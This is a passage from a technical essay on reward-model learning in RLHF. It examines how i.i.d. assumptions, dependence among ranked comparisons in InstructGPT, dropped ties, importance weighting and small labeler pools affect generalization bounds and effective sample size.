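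The exponent comes from balancing approximation error against estimation error. A network needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ nonzero weights to approximate a score of smoothness $\beta$ to within $\varepsilon$. The approximation contributes an error of about $\varepsilon^{1+\alpha}$, and estimating the weights from $n$ comparisons adds about $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}/n$. Setting the two errors equal and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the rate.

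With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=2$ and $d=16$, the exponent is $4/20$, so the bound shrinks as $n^{-0.2}$. Ignoring logarithms and constants, halving the bound takes $2^5=32$ times the data. Because KL divergence is roughly the square of the error in the probabilities, halving that error takes 1,024 times the data, compared with four times in the linear model.

Sixteen dimensions is small for an embedding. With 2,048, a normal width for a small language model, the exponent is about 0.002, and halving the bound takes $2^{513}$ times as much data. Even for $d=16$, the logarithms matter, because the depth $h$ must grow like $\log n$ and $K$ is about 10.6. If $C'=1$ and $h=\log n$, the right-hand side stays above $T$ until $n$ passes $10^{33}$. Since $R_T$ can never exceed $T$, the bound gives no information for smaller $n$. The theorem covers the hardest score of the given smoothness, and real scores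 may depend on only a few directions in the embedding, so results in practice can be far better. The theorem shows that the error eventually vanishes, but it gives no usable figure for a real dataset.

The theorem doesn't state the i.i.d. assumption, so it is easy to overlook. It enters through an inequality that Sun and Shen take from a 2022 paper by Thijs Bos and Johannes Schmidt-Hieber on classification with neural networks. That paper assumes the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as new examples. A simpler proof helps show how such an inequality depends on the assumption.

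### Uniform convergence

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the textbook argument for reward models in full. In a single sentence, it describes an annotator who chooses "according to their personal preferences" and the resulting dataset as i.i.d. The i.i.d. description fits a procedure that draws a new rater for each comparison.

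Let $\widehat{\mathcal L}(\theta)$ be the average log-loss of a reward model on the $n$ training comparisons and $\mathcal L(\theta)$ its expected log-loss on a new one. The fitted model $\hat\theta$ minimizes the first, and $\theta^\circ$, the best model in the family, minimizes the second. If the log-loss never exceeds $c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal L(\hat\theta)-\mathcal L(\theta^\circ)\;\le\;4\,\mathfrak R_n+c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

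The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how flexible the family of reward models is. If each comparison gets a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, then $\mathfrak R_n$ is the expected average agreement between the signs and the score differences of the model that matches them best. A family that can match any pattern of signs has a high complexity, and its training error is a poor guide to its error on new comparisons.

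The proof first notes that $\hat\theta$ does at least as well as $\theta^\circ$ on the training data. It can therefore do worse on new data only to the extent that training loss and expected loss disagree, and the left-hand side is at most twice the largest disagreement over the whole family. This holds for any data whatever. Write

$$G=\sup_\theta\big(\widehat{\mathcal L}(\theta)-\mathcal L(\theta)\big)$$

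for the largest disagreement in one direction (the other direction works in the same way).

Independence enters when the proof shows that $G$ stays close to its own average. Replacing one comparison changes $G$ by at most $c/n$. McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality states that if the comparisons are independent, then

$$P\big(G-\mathbb E\,G\ge\epsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\epsilon^2/c^2}.$$

When comparisons are independent, large deviations are unlikely because many comparisons would have to err in the same direction by coincidence. When they are dependent, their errors may be linked. If the records fall into independent groups of $m$ whose members can all change together, replacing one group can change $G$ by $mc/n$, and the second term of the bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt m$.

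It remains to bound the average of $G$, and for this the proof imagines a second sample of $n$ comparisons, the ghost sample, from the same distribution. The expected loss $\mathcal L(\theta)$ equals the average training loss over all possible ghost samples, so one can replace it by the loss on a ghost sample and get

$$\mathbb E\,G\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\sup_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i'(\theta)\big),$$

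where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th real comparison and $\ell_i'$ the loss on the $i$-th ghost. Swapping a real comparison with its ghost flips the sign of one term and leaves the joint distribution as it was. One may therefore put random signs in front of all the terms, and this leads to $2\mathfrak R_n$. (The last detail is that log-loss never changes faster than the score difference, so the complexity of the losses is no greater than that of the differences.)

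This symmetrization step also uses independence, since each swap must not affect the other comparisons. Its distinctive requirement, though, is a common distribution. The same source must supply the training comparisons, the hypothetical ghost sample, and the future comparisons to which the guarantee applies. If the comparisons are independent but come from different sources, each ghost comparison can be drawn from the same source as its original, and the proof still works. It then bounds the loss on a mixture of the past sources, and applying that bound to future queries requires an additional assumption.

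For the linear model with score differences of at most 2, $c$ is 2.13 and $\mathfrak R_n$ is at most $2/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the two terms of the bound are 0.08 and 0.058, so the fitted model's log-loss is at most 0.14 above that of the best linear model. For reference, guessing 0.5 every time gives a log-loss of 0.69. The bound does not depend on the number of features. If the comparisons came in groups of 100 that varied together, the second term alone would be 0.58 and the guarantee would be nearly worthless.

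### PAC-Bayes and algorithmic stability

Two papers from 2026 reach generalization bounds by other routes, and both keep the i.i.d. premise.

A PAC-Bayes bound concerns a model drawn at random from a distribution $Q$ that one chooses after seeing the data. The penalty for flexibility is the KL divergence of $Q$ from a distribution $P$ fixed beforehand. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, apply this idea to a reward model that first infers hidden variables, such as the importance of safety for a given prompt, and then computes a score from them. They assume that the $N$ training comparisons are i.i.d. draws from one unknown distribution. Their bound on the chance of ranking a new pair wrongly is the training error plus

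$$\sqrt{\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)+\tfrac52\log N+8}{2N-1}}.$$

The claim that the penalty becomes small in a large sample seems doubtful even if the data are i.i.d. $D$ sums a contribution from each of the $N$ comparisons in the training set. If the contributions average 0.5, then $D=0.5N$ and the square root tends to 0.5, which is the error rate of random guessing. $D$ also contains no term for the trained weights of the network that computes the scores, though those weights depend on the data too.

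A training procedure is algorithmically stable if replacing one training example hardly changes its performance on any other example. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) use stability in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* to show that a policy's performance on $n$ training prompts differs from its performance on new prompts by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms, provided the features of the training prompts cover enough of the feature space. They assume that the true rewards are known and linear, so their result does not cover errors in learning a reward model from raters' labels.

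Stability doesn't require independence, because it only concerns what would happen if one prompt in a dataset were different. Independence is needed for the theorem that uses stability to draw conclusions about new prompts. If a training set consisted of a thousand rewordings of one question, replacing any one of them would change very little, so the procedure could count as stable, but good performance on that set would be no evidence about other questions.

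### The closest fit depends on the queries

All these theorems compare the fitted model with the best model for a particular distribution of comparisons. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what "best" means when no scores reproduce the true preference probabilities.

Take a query $q$ with true preference probability $p(q)$, to which the model assigns $\sigma(d_\theta(q))$. The expected log-loss on this query is the log-loss of the true probability, which no model can change, plus the KL divergence between the two. Averaging over queries gives

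$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\text{constant}+\sum_q \tilde P(q)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(q)\,\big\|\,\sigma(d_\theta(q))\big),$$

where $\tilde P$ is the comparison distribution. If some $\theta$ matches every preference probability, all the divergences can be zero together and the weights $\tilde P(q)$ do not matter, as long as they are positive. Otherwise the model has to trade errors on some queries against errors on others, and $\tilde P$ sets the terms.

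In a hypothetical example, one prompt has three responses. $B$ is a good answer, $C$ is the same answer with a misspelled name, and $A$ is an answer in a different style. Raters who see $B$ next to $C$ notice the mistake, and 95% prefer $B$. Raters are more divided about style, and $A$ wins 60% of the time against either of the others. No Bradley-Terry scores fit all three rates, because the results against $C$ imply that $B$ beats $A$ with probability 0.93, while the actual rate is 0.40. With the score of $C$ set to zero, the best fits are as follows.

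| Share of comparisons ($A$–$B$, $B$–$C$, $A$–$C$) | Score of $A$ | Score of $B$ | Fitted probability that $A$ beats $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 1.31 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| one third each | 1.13 | 1.35 | 0.44 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.75 | 1.90 | 0.24 |

Most raters prefer $A$ to $B$, but only the first design ranks $A$ first. In the other two, the easy wins over $C$ cause $B$ to rank above $A$. Each row shows the limit for unlimited i.i.d. comparisons, so more data of the same kind would only make the developer more certain of the same ranking. The generalization bounds hold in every row because they guarantee good predictions for new queries drawn in the same proportions.

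The effect is stronger for the cycle of 80% preferences described earlier, where equal shares gave three equal scores. If one pair's share falls to 10% and the other two have 45% each, the scores become 0.69, 0 and −0.69, and the choice of rare pair alone determines which response ranks first.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on synthetic data. They trained a small network on preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model and on preferences altered to violate it while keeping the same closest fit. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error relative to that fit fell from 0.24 to 0.10 in the first case and from 0.25 to 0.07 in the second. The average error in the preference probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 in the first case, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 in the second, because more data cannot remove the part caused by misspecification.

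They also give a condition under which the Bradley-Terry form is exactly right: given the prompt, the winning and losing responses are independent draws, one from a distribution of winners and one from a distribution of losers. The true score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two distributions. This condition concerns the two responses within a comparison, so it can fail even if the comparisons are independent of each other. They say it is likely to fail when preferred responses are made by editing rejected ones, which is how $B$ and $C$ in the example are related.

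The condition also fails under another common practice, in which a developer draws $N$ responses from a language model, lets a judge pick the best, and pairs it with another response from the same batch. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that such data generally have no exact Bradley-Terry form, because winner and loser come from one set of candidates. If the loser comes from a separate draw, the form is exact and the fitted score preserves the judge's ranking, but the size of the score gaps depends on $N$. With many possible responses, the formula gives a gap of about $0.59\,(N-1)$ between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median. For the same responses and judge, the better response therefore wins with probability 0.64 when $N=2$ and 0.98 when $N=8$. As $N$ grows, the fits from same-batch pairs approach those from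 separate draws.

The choice of pairs affects the speed of learning even when the model is correct. Sun and Shen recommend asking raters to compare responses to different prompts, because the score gaps tend to be wider and mistakes rarer. In their Gaussian example, doubling the spread of scores raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. However, they note that their error bound favours pairs with similar scores, because it contains a factor $1/(p(1-p))$, which is about 4 for a near tie and about 100 at $p=0.99$. In their setting, the choice of pairs cannot change the target, because the true score is a smooth function of the embedding. If that assumption fails, the choice can also change what the model estimates.

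Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a set of pairs serves a given test distribution by its connectivity. Connectivity is small if two reward models can agree on nearly all the compared pairs and still disagree on the test responses. For linear reward models, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix like $\Sigma$. Their error bound again assumes i.i.d. comparisons and is inversely proportional to connectivity. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. Models trained on the two datasets that emphasize safety, which had the lowest connectivity, reached 74% and 75% accuracy. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity, reached 78%. Training on UltraFeedback's own pairs gave 82%, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger score gaps. This pattern fits the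 theory, but four datasets that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for it.

### Reweighting for a changed policy

Reinforcement learning changes the distribution of responses that the reward model has to score. The raters judged responses from an initial policy $\pi_0$, but training moves the language model to a policy $\pi$ that writes different responses. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the true human reward generally lies outside the model family, so the best fit for $\pi_0$'s responses is not the best fit for $\pi$'s, however many comparisons the developer has.

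Their remedy is importance weighting. Each old comparison gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(A\mid x)\,\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_0(A\mid x)\,\pi_0(B\mid x)},$$

so pairs that the new policy would produce more often count for more. The average weighted loss under $\pi_0$ then equals the average ordinary loss under $\pi$, and the developer can refit the reward model without new labels. If the weights never exceed $w_{\max}$, the uniform-convergence proof goes through with every loss multiplied by at most $w_{\max}$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

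$$\mathcal L_\pi(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal L_\pi(\theta^*)\;\le\;w_{\max}\left(4\,\mathfrak R_n+c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the reweighted fit and $\theta^*$ the best model for $\pi$'s responses.

The prompt distribution and the preference probability cancel out of the formula for $w$, but only if neither has changed. The method therefore corrects for a change in the responses but not for a change in the prompts, the raters or their opinions. The original comparisons must still be i.i.d., and the developer must know the probability of each response under $\pi_0$.

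The proof also treats the weights as fixed before the data arrive. In the algorithm, $\pi$ is trained using a reward model that was itself fitted to these comparisons, so the weights depend on the labels they multiply. The argument would hold if the refit used a separate set of comparisons, but this would require splitting the data.

The size of $w_{\max}$ is a more immediate problem. If the new policy makes each of 50 words twice as likely in both responses, the weight is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and the bound is too large to be useful. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights in their language-model experiments, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns $10^{30}$ into 1.07 and $10^{-30}$ into 0.93. They acknowledge that flattening brings back some bias. With weights this close to 1, however, the refit is close to ordinary training on the old data, and the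 consistency result does not cover it.

The gains in the experiments were nevertheless sizeable. In a two-dimensional toy problem with unflattened weights, three rounds of refitting and policy training came close to the best policy, while standard training stalled. For language models, a large reward model replaced the human raters, both labelling the data and judging the results. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, standard reinforcement learning beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time and the new method beat them 73.6% of the time, averaged over three runs. The gains were smaller on a chatbot task, where the win rate with the same base model rose from 21.3% to about 25%. When GPT-4.1 nano did the labelling and judging for the summarization task instead, the new method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

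Much of this improvement may come from a change to the penalty rather than from the weights. The penalty normally keeps the policy near the original language model, but after each round this method measures distance from the latest policy instead. In a single-run comparison, standard training reached 59.6%, standard training with only the new penalty reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The penalty accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The other ablation reset parts of the training algorithm and barely helped. Neither ablation refits the reward model with equal weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining four points comes from the reweighting and how much from fitting the reward model again.

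## Several comparisons from one ranked prompt in InstructGPT

All the bounds so far shrink as $n$, the number of independent comparisons, grows. For InstructGPT, $n$ isn't obvious. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had a labeler rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses gives a winner for every pair, so it yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The 33,207 training prompts therefore gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before the team dropped tied pairs.

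### Overfitting in a single pass

When the team shuffled these comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass through it. They then made each prompt one training example, with the loss

$$-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,w)-r(x,l)\big),$$

where the sum runs over all pairs from the ranking, $w$ is the higher-ranked response and $l$ the lower. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. This saved computation, because the network had to process each response only once. Ouyang and colleagues also report much better accuracy and log-loss on validation data, though without figures. Several passes over the grouped data still overfit quickly.

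The main text of the InstructGPT paper attributes the overfitting to correlation between comparisons from the same labeling task, and a footnote gives a more specific mechanism. If every comparison is a separate data point, each response can be used in up to $K-1$ gradient updates, or eight when there are nine responses. The model tended to overfit when it saw the same data twice, so repeating responses within a single pass also caused overfitting.

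The footnote's mechanism would work even if the labels were independent. Suppose 36 different people had each independently judged one of the 36 pairs. A shuffled pass would still have trained the network on every response eight times, and a network with six billion weights can memorize a good deal from eight exposures. Grouping the comparisons also leaves the labels exactly as dependent as they were. If every prompt had the same number of responses, the shuffled and grouped datasets would have the same total loss, and so the same best fit, and only the path of training would differ. The result is therefore decent evidence that repetition harms a large network, but weak evidence about how much information the comparisons share. Training on shuffled independent labels for the same pairs would have separated the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

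Dependence may still have contributed. During a first pass through independent examples, each example is new to the model, so the loss when it arrives is a fair estimate of the loss on future data. In the shuffled dataset, the model reached the last comparison from a prompt after training on the other 35, which often determine the answer (if $A$ beat $B$ and $B$ beat $C$, then $A$ beat $C$). Grouping each prompt's comparisons makes the loss a fair estimate again, provided the prompts are independent.

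### Dependence by construction

If the labels were independent, the 36 comparisons among nine responses could come out in $2^{36}$ ways, or about 69 billion. A ranking can produce only $9!=362{,}880$ of these, about one in 190,000, because it excludes every pattern that contains a cycle.

Theorists usually describe rankings with the Plackett-Luce model. The labeler picks a favourite with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the response's score, then repeats this with the remaining responses until all are ranked. Under this model, the comparison between any two responses follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so each label's noise $V_i$ still has mean zero and the parameter being estimated is still $\theta^\star$. But the cross terms in the proof for linear rewards no longer vanish, because a response that beats one response is more likely to beat another, as with the Gumbel biases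 described earlier.

Survey statisticians measure the cost of such dependence by the design effect, the factor by which it multiplies the variance of an estimate. Suppose a prompt supplies $m$ comparisons, and let $g_1,\dots,g_m$ be their contributions to the gradient in some direction, each with mean zero and variance $s^2$. If any two have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m g_i\Big)=ms^2+m(m-1)\rho s^2=ms^2\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

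If the $m$ contributions from one prompt were independent, their sum would have variance $ms^2$. A correlation of $\rho$ between them multiplies this variance by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, and the effective sample size is $m$ divided by the design effect. With $m=36$ and $\rho=0.2$, the design effect is $1+35\times0.2=8$, so 36,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 4,500 independent ones. A standard error that ignores the grouping is too small by a factor of $\sqrt8$, or about 2.8.

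One prompt gives at most $1/\rho$ effective comparisons, which is 5 here, however many responses the labeler ranks. Ranking four responses gives 3, and ranking nine gives 4.5. If most of the labeling effort goes into reading responses, and $\rho$ stays at 0.2, rankings of four are the most efficient, at 0.75 effective comparisons per response read. Rankings of nine give 0.5, the same as plain pairs.

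The value 0.2 is only an illustration, since Ouyang and colleagues do not report a correlation. One can calculate the design effect exactly in some simple cases. If a ranking follows the Plackett-Luce model and all $K$ responses have equal scores, the design effect is $(K+1)/3$, or 3.3 for nine responses. If instead the nine responses have evenly spaced lengths and labelers rank purely by length, longest first or shortest first with equal chance, the design effect for the weight on length is 26.7, even though each response in a pair is still equally likely to be preferred.

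| Relation among the 36 comparisons | Design effect | Effective comparisons from 1,000 rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 36,000 |
| Plackett-Luce ranking of equally good responses | 3.3 | 10,800 |
| Equal correlations of 0.2 | 8 | 4,500 |
| Ranking by length, direction chosen at random | 26.7 | 1,350 |
| Copies of one comparison | 36 | 1,000 |

Real labelers probably fall in the middle rows. A labeler who misreads the prompt, or wants a short answer to it, shifts many of the 36 comparisons in the same direction, and the Plackett-Luce model does not account for that.

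The same arithmetic supports the weighting in InstructGPT's loss. The loss divides by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine responses counts as much as a prompt with four. If the comparisons were shuffled individually, the prompt with nine responses would count six times as much. With $\rho=0.2$, it would count 1.5 times as much under the most precise weighting, so equal weights are much closer to the ideal than the weights from shuffling.

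### Counting rankings instead of pairs

Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to rankings by treating each ranking as a single draw, so $n$ is the number of rankings. They assume that rankings are independent given the queries and follow the Plackett-Luce model. They analyze an estimator that, like InstructGPT's, splits every ranking into pairs and maximizes the Bradley-Terry likelihood. They prove the same bound for it as for separate pairs, except that $\Sigma$ is averaged over all pairs within all rankings. The number of comparisons per ranking doesn't appear in the bound.

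In the product formula from the earlier proof, the expectation now splits into a factor for each ranking instead of each label. Within a ranking, the proof can allow for the worst case, in which all $m$ labels err together. That multiplies the variance by $m$ and exactly cancels the gain from having $m$ comparisons. The theorem therefore treats 1,000 rankings of nine as 1,000 comparisons, as in the last row of the table. With 100 features and $\delta=0.05$, the square root in the bound is 0.32. It would be 0.15 with the effective sample size of 4,500, and 0.05 if all 36,000 comparisons were counted as independent, which no theorem supports. Because the argument allows for the worst case, it holds under any dependence within a ranking, as long as each pair follows the Bradley-Terry formula and the rankings are independent of each other.

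The alternative is to maximize the Plackett-Luce likelihood of whole rankings. Zhu and colleagues' bound for this estimator has an extra factor of $K^4$ inside the square root, which makes it 81 times larger for nine responses, and a smaller $\gamma$ as well. They say that the dependence on $K$ is probably loose, and their large-sample result points the other way: the full-ranking estimator has the smaller variance. The variance of the split estimator takes what statisticians call the sandwich form,

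$$H^{-1}GH^{-1},$$

where $H$ is the expected curvature of a ranking's loss and $G$ is the variance of its gradient. If the pairs were independent, $G$ would equal $H$ and the formula would reduce to $H^{-1}$, the variance that ordinary software reports. To get correct standard errors from split rankings, one adds up the gradients within each ranking before computing $G$.

Splitting loses little precision when the responses have equal scores. In that case, a Plackett-Luce ranking of nine responses gives the full-ranking estimator as much precision as 12.3 independent comparisons would, and the split estimator as much as 10.8 would, so splitting requires about 14% more rankings for the same precision. With four responses, it requires about 6% more. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) reaches a compatible conclusion in a different setting, where each user has their own scores and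 the table of scores has low rank. Its bounds for split pairs are comparable to those for whole rankings when the rankings are complete.

A third option is to keep only pairs that share no response. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) does this to test whether two groups rank items differently. Under the Plackett-Luce model these pairs are independent, so the ordinary theorems apply. But nine responses yield only four such pairs, and keeping only those discards more than half of the information in the equal-score case. A labeler's habits could also make the four pairs dependent.

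More recent experiments have not settled whether whole rankings are better in practice. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had a vision-language model rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm, then trained one reward model on the whole rankings and another on the same rankings split into pairs. In two of the three tasks, one of these two approaches had the highest average success rate among the preference-based methods. Whole rankings of at least one size were competitive in every task, but testing three sizes gave them three chances against the methods that compare two images at a time. Katkuri and colleagues also describe work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which longer rankings improve efficiency in theory, but split rankings do better in experiments. Mixed results are not surprising, because for rankings of three to five equally good items, the predicted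 advantage of the full likelihood is only 4% to 9% in sample size, which would be hard to detect in a robotics experiment.

### Dropped ties

The results for split rankings assume that labelers rank every response. InstructGPT's interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the team dropped those pairs. Dropping them can change the quantity being estimated as well as the error rate.

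Suppose the true score difference is 1 and the labeler perceives it with logistic noise, declaring a tie whenever the perceived difference is smaller than 1. Among the pairs that remain, the better response wins 81% of the time, compared with 73% if there were no ties. The fitted difference converges to 1.43 instead of 1. For a true difference of 2 it converges to 2.74, which is less than twice 1.43, so three evenly spaced responses no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In this example, the fitted scores keep the responses in the correct order but make the gaps between them too large.

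Related problems arise when a ranking is incomplete for other reasons. In a simulation, *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) used partial orderings, which fix only some positions in the ranking. An estimator that gave equal weight to randomly chosen pairs did not converge to the true scores. With suitably weighted pairs, the squared error fell in proportion to $1/n$. Those weights were not designed for ties like the ones in InstructGPT, where it would be better to model a tie as a third possible label.

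### A bound based on shared responses

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes another way for comparisons to overlap, besides ranking. A person watches clips of a robot and compares each new clip either with the previous one (sequential comparison) or with the best one so far (root comparison). The method then infers further comparisons by transitivity. On average, 100 answers produce about 139 comparisons in the sequential version and 192 in the root version.

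To bound the error, Hwang and colleagues draw a dependency graph with a dot for each comparison and a line between any two that depend on each other. Let $S$ be the number of comparisons and $\kappa$ the largest number of lines at any dot. With high probability, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa+1}{S}}\times\text{(a factor for model flexibility and confidence)}.$$

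Such bounds rely on the fact that comparisons can always be sorted into $\kappa+1$ groups so that no two comparisons in the same group are dependent. The ordinary theory then applies to each group. In effect, $S$ dependent comparisons count as $S/(\kappa+1)$ independent ones. In a Plackett-Luce ranking of nine responses, each comparison shares a response with 14 others, so $\kappa = 14$ and 36,000 comparisons count as 2,400. That is more than the 1,000 that Zhu and colleagues' bound allows, but it holds only if comparisons with no response in common are independent.

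Hwang and colleagues' own method does poorly by this measure. For a round of 100 answers and a failure probability of 5%, their limit on $\kappa$ is about 10 for sequential comparison and 194 for root comparison. A round is then equivalent to 100 independent comparisons when every answer concerns two fresh clips, about 13 with sequential comparison, and only about one with root comparison. Hwang and colleagues correctly emphasize that all three error bounds still go to zero as the number of rounds grows, but the rate in rounds does not show this difference within a round.

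The experiments gave nearly the opposite order. Root comparison beat ordinary pairs by 29% in average reward on simulated locomotion tasks and by 25% in success rate on manipulation tasks, while sequential comparison gained 10% and 1%. On a real robot arm, success rates were 34% for pairs, 41% for sequential comparison and 51% for root comparison. The bound guards against the worst dependence that the graph permits, and actual dependence can be much milder. The simulations also favoured the method, because simulated raters never made mistakes and every inferred label was correct. With noisy raters, an inferred label can repeat an error in the answers it came from. (Five people did train models from scratch, and root comparison won there too, but that is a very small sample.)

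### Comparisons as a network of responses

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, represent responses as points in a graph. Lines join responses that a rater has compared, as well as responses whose scores are already related under the pretrained model. Each line has some uncertainty, and the uncertainty about how two responses compare is that of the path between them with the least uncertainty. The paper measures a dataset's quality by averaging this uncertainty over all pairs of responses. The analysis considers a single fixed prompt.

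They use this network to compare two ways of writing responses. In a chain dataset, the language model writes every response independently. In a tree dataset, responses branch off from shared openings, which makes them dependent. If tasks are diverse and the links between related responses stay noisy, the tree has less uncertainty, by a factor of $(\log S)^{1-\alpha}/\log\log S$. Here $S$ is the number of comparisons, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly finer groupings of the responses become uniform. If the links become very precise, the chain has less uncertainty, by a factor of $(\log S)^{2\alpha/(2+\alpha)}$. With 20,000 comparisons and $\alpha=0.5$, these factors are about 1.4 and 2.5, ignoring constants. In the other cases they consider, the two designs are equivalent.

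In experiments with about 20,000 comparisons per dataset, language models trained on the tree-based reward model beat those trained on the chain-based one 74% of the time in conversation, 63% on school mathematics and 58% on summarizing dialogues. GPT-4 labelled the comparisons and judged the results. When it labelled the tree data, the shared opening was treated as part of the prompt to focus the comparison on the parts that differed. Some of the gain may come from these easier judgements.

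Qiu and colleagues model dependence among responses, which a developer can choose and which may help. Their network gives each comparison its own noise, so it does not capture the errors shared by 36 comparisons from one person's ranking. Treating that ranking as 36 separate lines in the network would overstate its information, just as counting it as 36 independent labels would.

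## A small pool of labelers who each judge many comparisons

If we count rankings instead of pairs, InstructGPT has about 33,000 units of data, but only about 40 people produced them. If they split the work evenly, each ranked responses to more than 800 prompts. A labeler who likes short answers brings that preference to each prompt, so two rankings by the same person are dependent even if the prompts are unrelated.

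### InstructGPT's labelers and the checks on them

Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI using a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, then made the final choice subjectively. This was a sensible way to hire careful workers, but it favoured people who already agreed with OpenAI's researchers, so the 40 labelers are not a random sample of any wider population.

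To see whether the results extended to other people, the team hired more labelers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and used none of their labels for training. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labelers. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% among the training labelers.

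In the five-group test described earlier, the reward model's accuracy was 72.4% for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% for labelers in the group left out.

Disagreement between labelers limits how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose a share $s$ of labelers prefers the more popular response to a query. Two random labelers then agree with probability $s^2+(1-s)^2$, while a model that isn't told who is judging can be right with probability at most $s$. If $s$ is the same for every query, 72.6% agreement implies a maximum accuracy of about 84%. If every query is either unanimous or evenly split, the maximum is only 73%. So the reward model may have been close to the best possible accuracy, but its accuracy was still 2.8 points lower on unfamiliar labelers.

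That is decent evidence that the reward model learned more than the quirks of a few people. But all the labelers came from the same two vendors and did the same kind of paid work. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35 and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Neither check would detect a preference shared by the whole pool. For example, Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility. Held-out labelers given the same instructions would probably reward hedging too.

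The comparison with GPT-3 is also a fairly easy test. The training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and a preference that strong could hold even among people with considerably different tastes. It is weaker evidence about whether two groups would agree when choosing between two good answers.

### The variance of an average preference

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two responses. Rater $k$ prefers the longer one at rate $p_k$ over many queries, and these rates have mean $p$ and standard deviation $\tau$ across the population of raters. The developer draws $m$ raters at random, collects $n/m$ labels from each on fresh queries, and computes $\bar z$, the share of all $n$ labels that favor the longer response.

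Given the raters, the expected value of $\bar z$ is the average of their $m$ rates, which has variance $\tau^2/m$. The individual labels scatter around that average. A label from rater $k$ has variance $p_k(1-p_k)$, whose average over the population is $p(1-p)-\tau^2$. Adding the two sources gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar z)=\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{p(1-p)-\tau^2}{n}\;\approx\;\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

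The number of labels appears only in the second term. With $\tau=0.1$, $m=40$ and $n=33{,}000$, the rater term has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points and the label term at most 0.3. An analysis that treats the labels as independent reports only the label term.

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model on 21,474 comparisons from 1,113 participants in PRISM. The last row of the table uses those numbers for contrast. All rows assume $p=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, and the standard deviations are in percentage points.

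| Raters | Labels | Rater term | Label term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 33,000 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 1,000,000 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 80 | 33,000 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,113 | 21,474 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Increasing the number of labels from 33,000 to a million barely reduces the total, but doubling the number of raters cuts it by more than a quarter. In effective sample size, 33,000 labels from 40 raters are equivalent to about 970 labels from 970 different people, and no number of labels from those 40 raters could be equivalent to more than 1,000. The PRISM figure may be too optimistic, because participants from 75 countries could easily differ more than contractors from two vendors, but even with $\tau=0.2$ the total would be only 0.7.

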